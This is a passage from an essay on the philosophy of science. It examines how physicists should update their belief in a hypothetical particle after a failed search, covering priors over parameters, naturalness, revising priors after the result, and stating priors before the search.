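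Her example is a small bump that both large LHC experiments reported near 750 GeV in December 2015. It inspired about 500 theoretical papers but disappeared when the experiments collected more data. She doubts that a Bayesian analysis of such searches is realistic, because physicists would need priors for many uncertain background quantities and would have to say how probable the data are if the true explanation is one nobody has thought of.

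In the mass example, the claim that no such particle exists below 1,000 GeV has passed a severe test, but the claim that none exists at any mass has not, because a particle of 5,000 GeV would have produced the same data. Physicists with very different priors could accept both conclusions, which give much the same information as a chart of Bayes factors.

However, the report doesn't establish how strongly to believe in the particle, or whether a collider that could find it up to 3,000 GeV would be worth building. Mayo might say that these are questions of plausibility, which she separates from evidence. Physicists had good reasons to believe in the Higgs boson before they built the collider, she says, but that was very different from having evidence of a discovery. The distinction is useful, but funding agencies still have to decide whether to fund the new collider. A physicist who supports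 it because they think the particle is probably just out of reach is relying on a parameter prior without stating it.

### Whether parameter ranges have probabilities

Most of these responses assume that it makes sense to assign probabilities to the possible values of a constant of nature. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, rejects that assumption for fundamental physics. She is arguing against naturalness, but her objection applies to any prior over such a constant.

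Astronomers can estimate how probable a certain kind of solar system is by counting solar systems, but we observe only one set of laws of nature. Physicists therefore have to assume a probability distribution for a parameter, and Hossenfelder argues that their conclusions simply repeat the assumption. If they assume a width of about 1, values near 1 look typical, and if they assume a width of 10^-14, values near 10^-14 do. Judging the second distribution to be contrived requires a probability distribution over distributions, and then another over those, without end. She adds that by Occam's razor the distribution is unnecessary, since a theory needs only one value for each parameter.

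One of her examples is a null result, the early failure to detect stellar parallax. If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Early astronomers could not see any shift, and critics argued that the Earth could not be moving, because if it were, the stars would have to be unnaturally far away. The critics had no data on the distances between stars and wrongly assumed that these would be similar to the distances between planets. The stars really are that far away, and astronomers did not measure a parallax until the 1830s.

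This shows how badly a parameter prior can mislead people, but it is less clear that they would do better without one. With a log-uniform prior on the distance to the stars, spanning many orders of magnitude, the missing parallax would have lowered credence in a moving Earth only a little. With no prior, the critics could not have said how strongly it counted against a moving Earth.

Grinbaum (2009), in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?*, makes a related objection. He calls these probabilities *Gedankenfrequenz*, or frequency in thought, because physicists count how often a value would occur among imaginary worlds. The answer depends on an arbitrary limit on how far those worlds extend. Raising the limit makes small values seem rarer, though nothing in nature has changed. Grinbaum accepts such reasoning as a bet on what future experiments will show and as a guide to which models to study,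 but not as evidence that a model is true.

#### Uncertainty without randomness

According to Fowlie, James Wells argued in 2025 that naturalness arguments work only if some random process selected the parameters. If the parameters are "just so", Wells says, it is a fallacy to call any value improbable.

Fowlie replies that the probabilities describe our lack of knowledge and require no randomness in nature. He imagines a computer program that prints either 0 or 1. It might be printing the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which is fixed, or the output of a random source. Someone who can't see how the program works is uncertain in both cases and can express that uncertainty as a probability. Similarly, a particle's mass may have a single fixed value even though a physicist assigns probabilities to many possible values. Those probabilities describe the physicist's uncertainty and add nothing to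 the theory, so Occam's razor gives no reason to reject them.

That is a good answer to the objection that the probabilities are meaningless, but not to the objection that they are arbitrary. Fowlie himself describes uncertainty as personal and subjective.

*Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018) describes a moderate position: whatever the right distribution is, it is probably close to flat over a region much larger than the tiny one being considered, so a tiny region generally deserves a small probability. This would show that a failed search covering a millionth of the possibilities hardly lowers belief. It doesn't settle how much belief should fall after a failed search that covers a tenth of the probability under a flat prior and two-thirds under a log-uniform one.

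#### What the sceptic gives up

*Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018) describes a dilemma in which judging a theory's plausibility requires probabilities for its parameters, but any explicit choice of them is highly controversial. Dawid and Wells accept that the probabilities are needed and argue that a Bayesian cannot consistently refuse to choose them. To apply Bayes' rule to a null result, a physicist needs the probability of that result on every hypothesis, including the hypothesis that the particle exists with an unknown mass. If the possible masses have no probabilities, this number could be anything from 0 to 1, so the result can't provide significant evidence for or against the theory. Dawid and Wells concede that it may still be clear whether belief in the theory should rise or fall, but not by how much.

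Their reply works better for null results than for discoveries. We can interpret an unmistakable discovery, like the fossil in Strevens's example, without a parameter prior. So a sceptic about parameter probabilities can learn a great deal from a successful search, but can learn from a failed one only the direction in which belief should change. This position is consistent and close to that of physicists who think the LHC's null results should not reduce belief in supersymmetry.

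However, someone who rejects parameter probabilities cannot consistently say that the collider has ruled out most of the places where supersymmetry could be. Dawid and Wells point out that both sides use such probabilities. Critics of supersymmetry stress how much of its parameter space the searches have excluded, and supporters stress that the theory predicted the Higgs mass within a narrow range.

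### Changing the prior after the result

Physicists should also sometimes change a parameter prior after they have seen the result. For example, the overconfident estimates of the proton's lifetime would have been a mistake even if the search had succeeded. Better theoretical work could have exposed them before the search. A physicist who discovers such a mistake should correct the prior and redo the update from the beginning.

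Other revisions have no justification except the result itself. Hossenfelder says that theorists have repeatedly revised the expected interaction strength of WIMPs to keep it below the experimental limits. Grinbaum describes a similar change in the standard for naturalness. In the 1980s, Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice measured how sensitive a theory's prediction for the Z boson's mass is to small changes in its parameters. They set the limit for a natural theory at 10, so that a 1% change in a parameter could change the mass by at most 10%. Ten years later, experiments had constrained the leading supersymmetric model so tightly that it could count as natural only if the limit rose to 20, and physicists came to accept 20 as reasonable.

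A series of such revisions can hide a large drop in credence. Suppose a theorist says before each of five searches that the search has an even chance of finding the particle if it exists. Five failures should divide the odds by 32 and lower a credence of 50% to 3%. If the theorist instead moves the expected range just below the new limit after each failure and starts again from 50%, their credence is still 50% after the fifth.

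#### Versions proposed after the search

A new version of a theory is harder to judge if someone proposes it after the search. Hossenfelder gives the example of the axion. After experiments ruled out the original version, theorists changed the theory to make the particle much harder to detect. This "invisible axion" is now a leading candidate for dark matter. Hossenfelder presents this as a warning, but theorists also had a reason to keep the axion. Physicists had proposed it to explain why a certain symmetry holds for the strong force, and that still needed an explanation. Experimenters have since found ways to search for the new version.

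As with split supersymmetry, the new version should get the credence it would have deserved before the search. Suppose a physicist who used the original log-uniform prior realises after the null result that the particle could also have a mass between 10,000 and 10^7 GeV. She decides that, before the search, she would have given this heavier version a credence of 5% and lowered her credence that there is no particle from 50% to 45%.

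| | Before the search | Share that survives | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle of 10 to 10,000 GeV | 50% | 1/3 | 25% |
| Particle of 10,000 to 10^7 GeV | 5% | 1 | 7.5% |
| No particle | 45% | 1 | 67.5% |

Her total credence in the particle is now 32.5%. That is more than the 25% she had before she thought of the heavier version, but well below the 55% she would have had before the search if she had already thought of it. This figure depends on her 5% estimate for the heavier version, which she made after seeing the null result. If she had estimated 20%, her credence would now be 55%, and the search would seem not to have lowered it from the 50% she started with.

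#### Stating the prior in advance

Publishing the prior before the search removes this problem, because it fixes the detection chance s, and therefore the size of the drop in belief, before anyone knows the result. Brown and Batygin published their list of 100,000 possible versions of Planet Nine in 2021. When the Pan-STARRS1 search found nothing, astronomers could dispute whether the list was a good one, but they could not change how many of the listed planets the search would have found.

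It also prevents people from using different priors for different purposes. A theorist has a reason to choose a high s when arguing for an experiment and a low s after it has found nothing. Hossenfelder notes that naturalness led many physicists to expect new particles at the LHC and was a reason for building dozens of experiments to look for WIMPs, axions and signs of grand unification. Anyone who argued for an experiment by claiming an 80% chance of finding the particle if it exists should divide their odds that it exists by five when the experiment finds nothing.

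Stating a prior in advance does not make it reasonable, and the physicists in the mass example would still disagree. They would at least know before the search how far a null result should change each of their minds. A theorist would also be free to publish a prior so wide that no null result would matter much, but would then have to admit in advance that the search would probably find nothing even if the particle existed.
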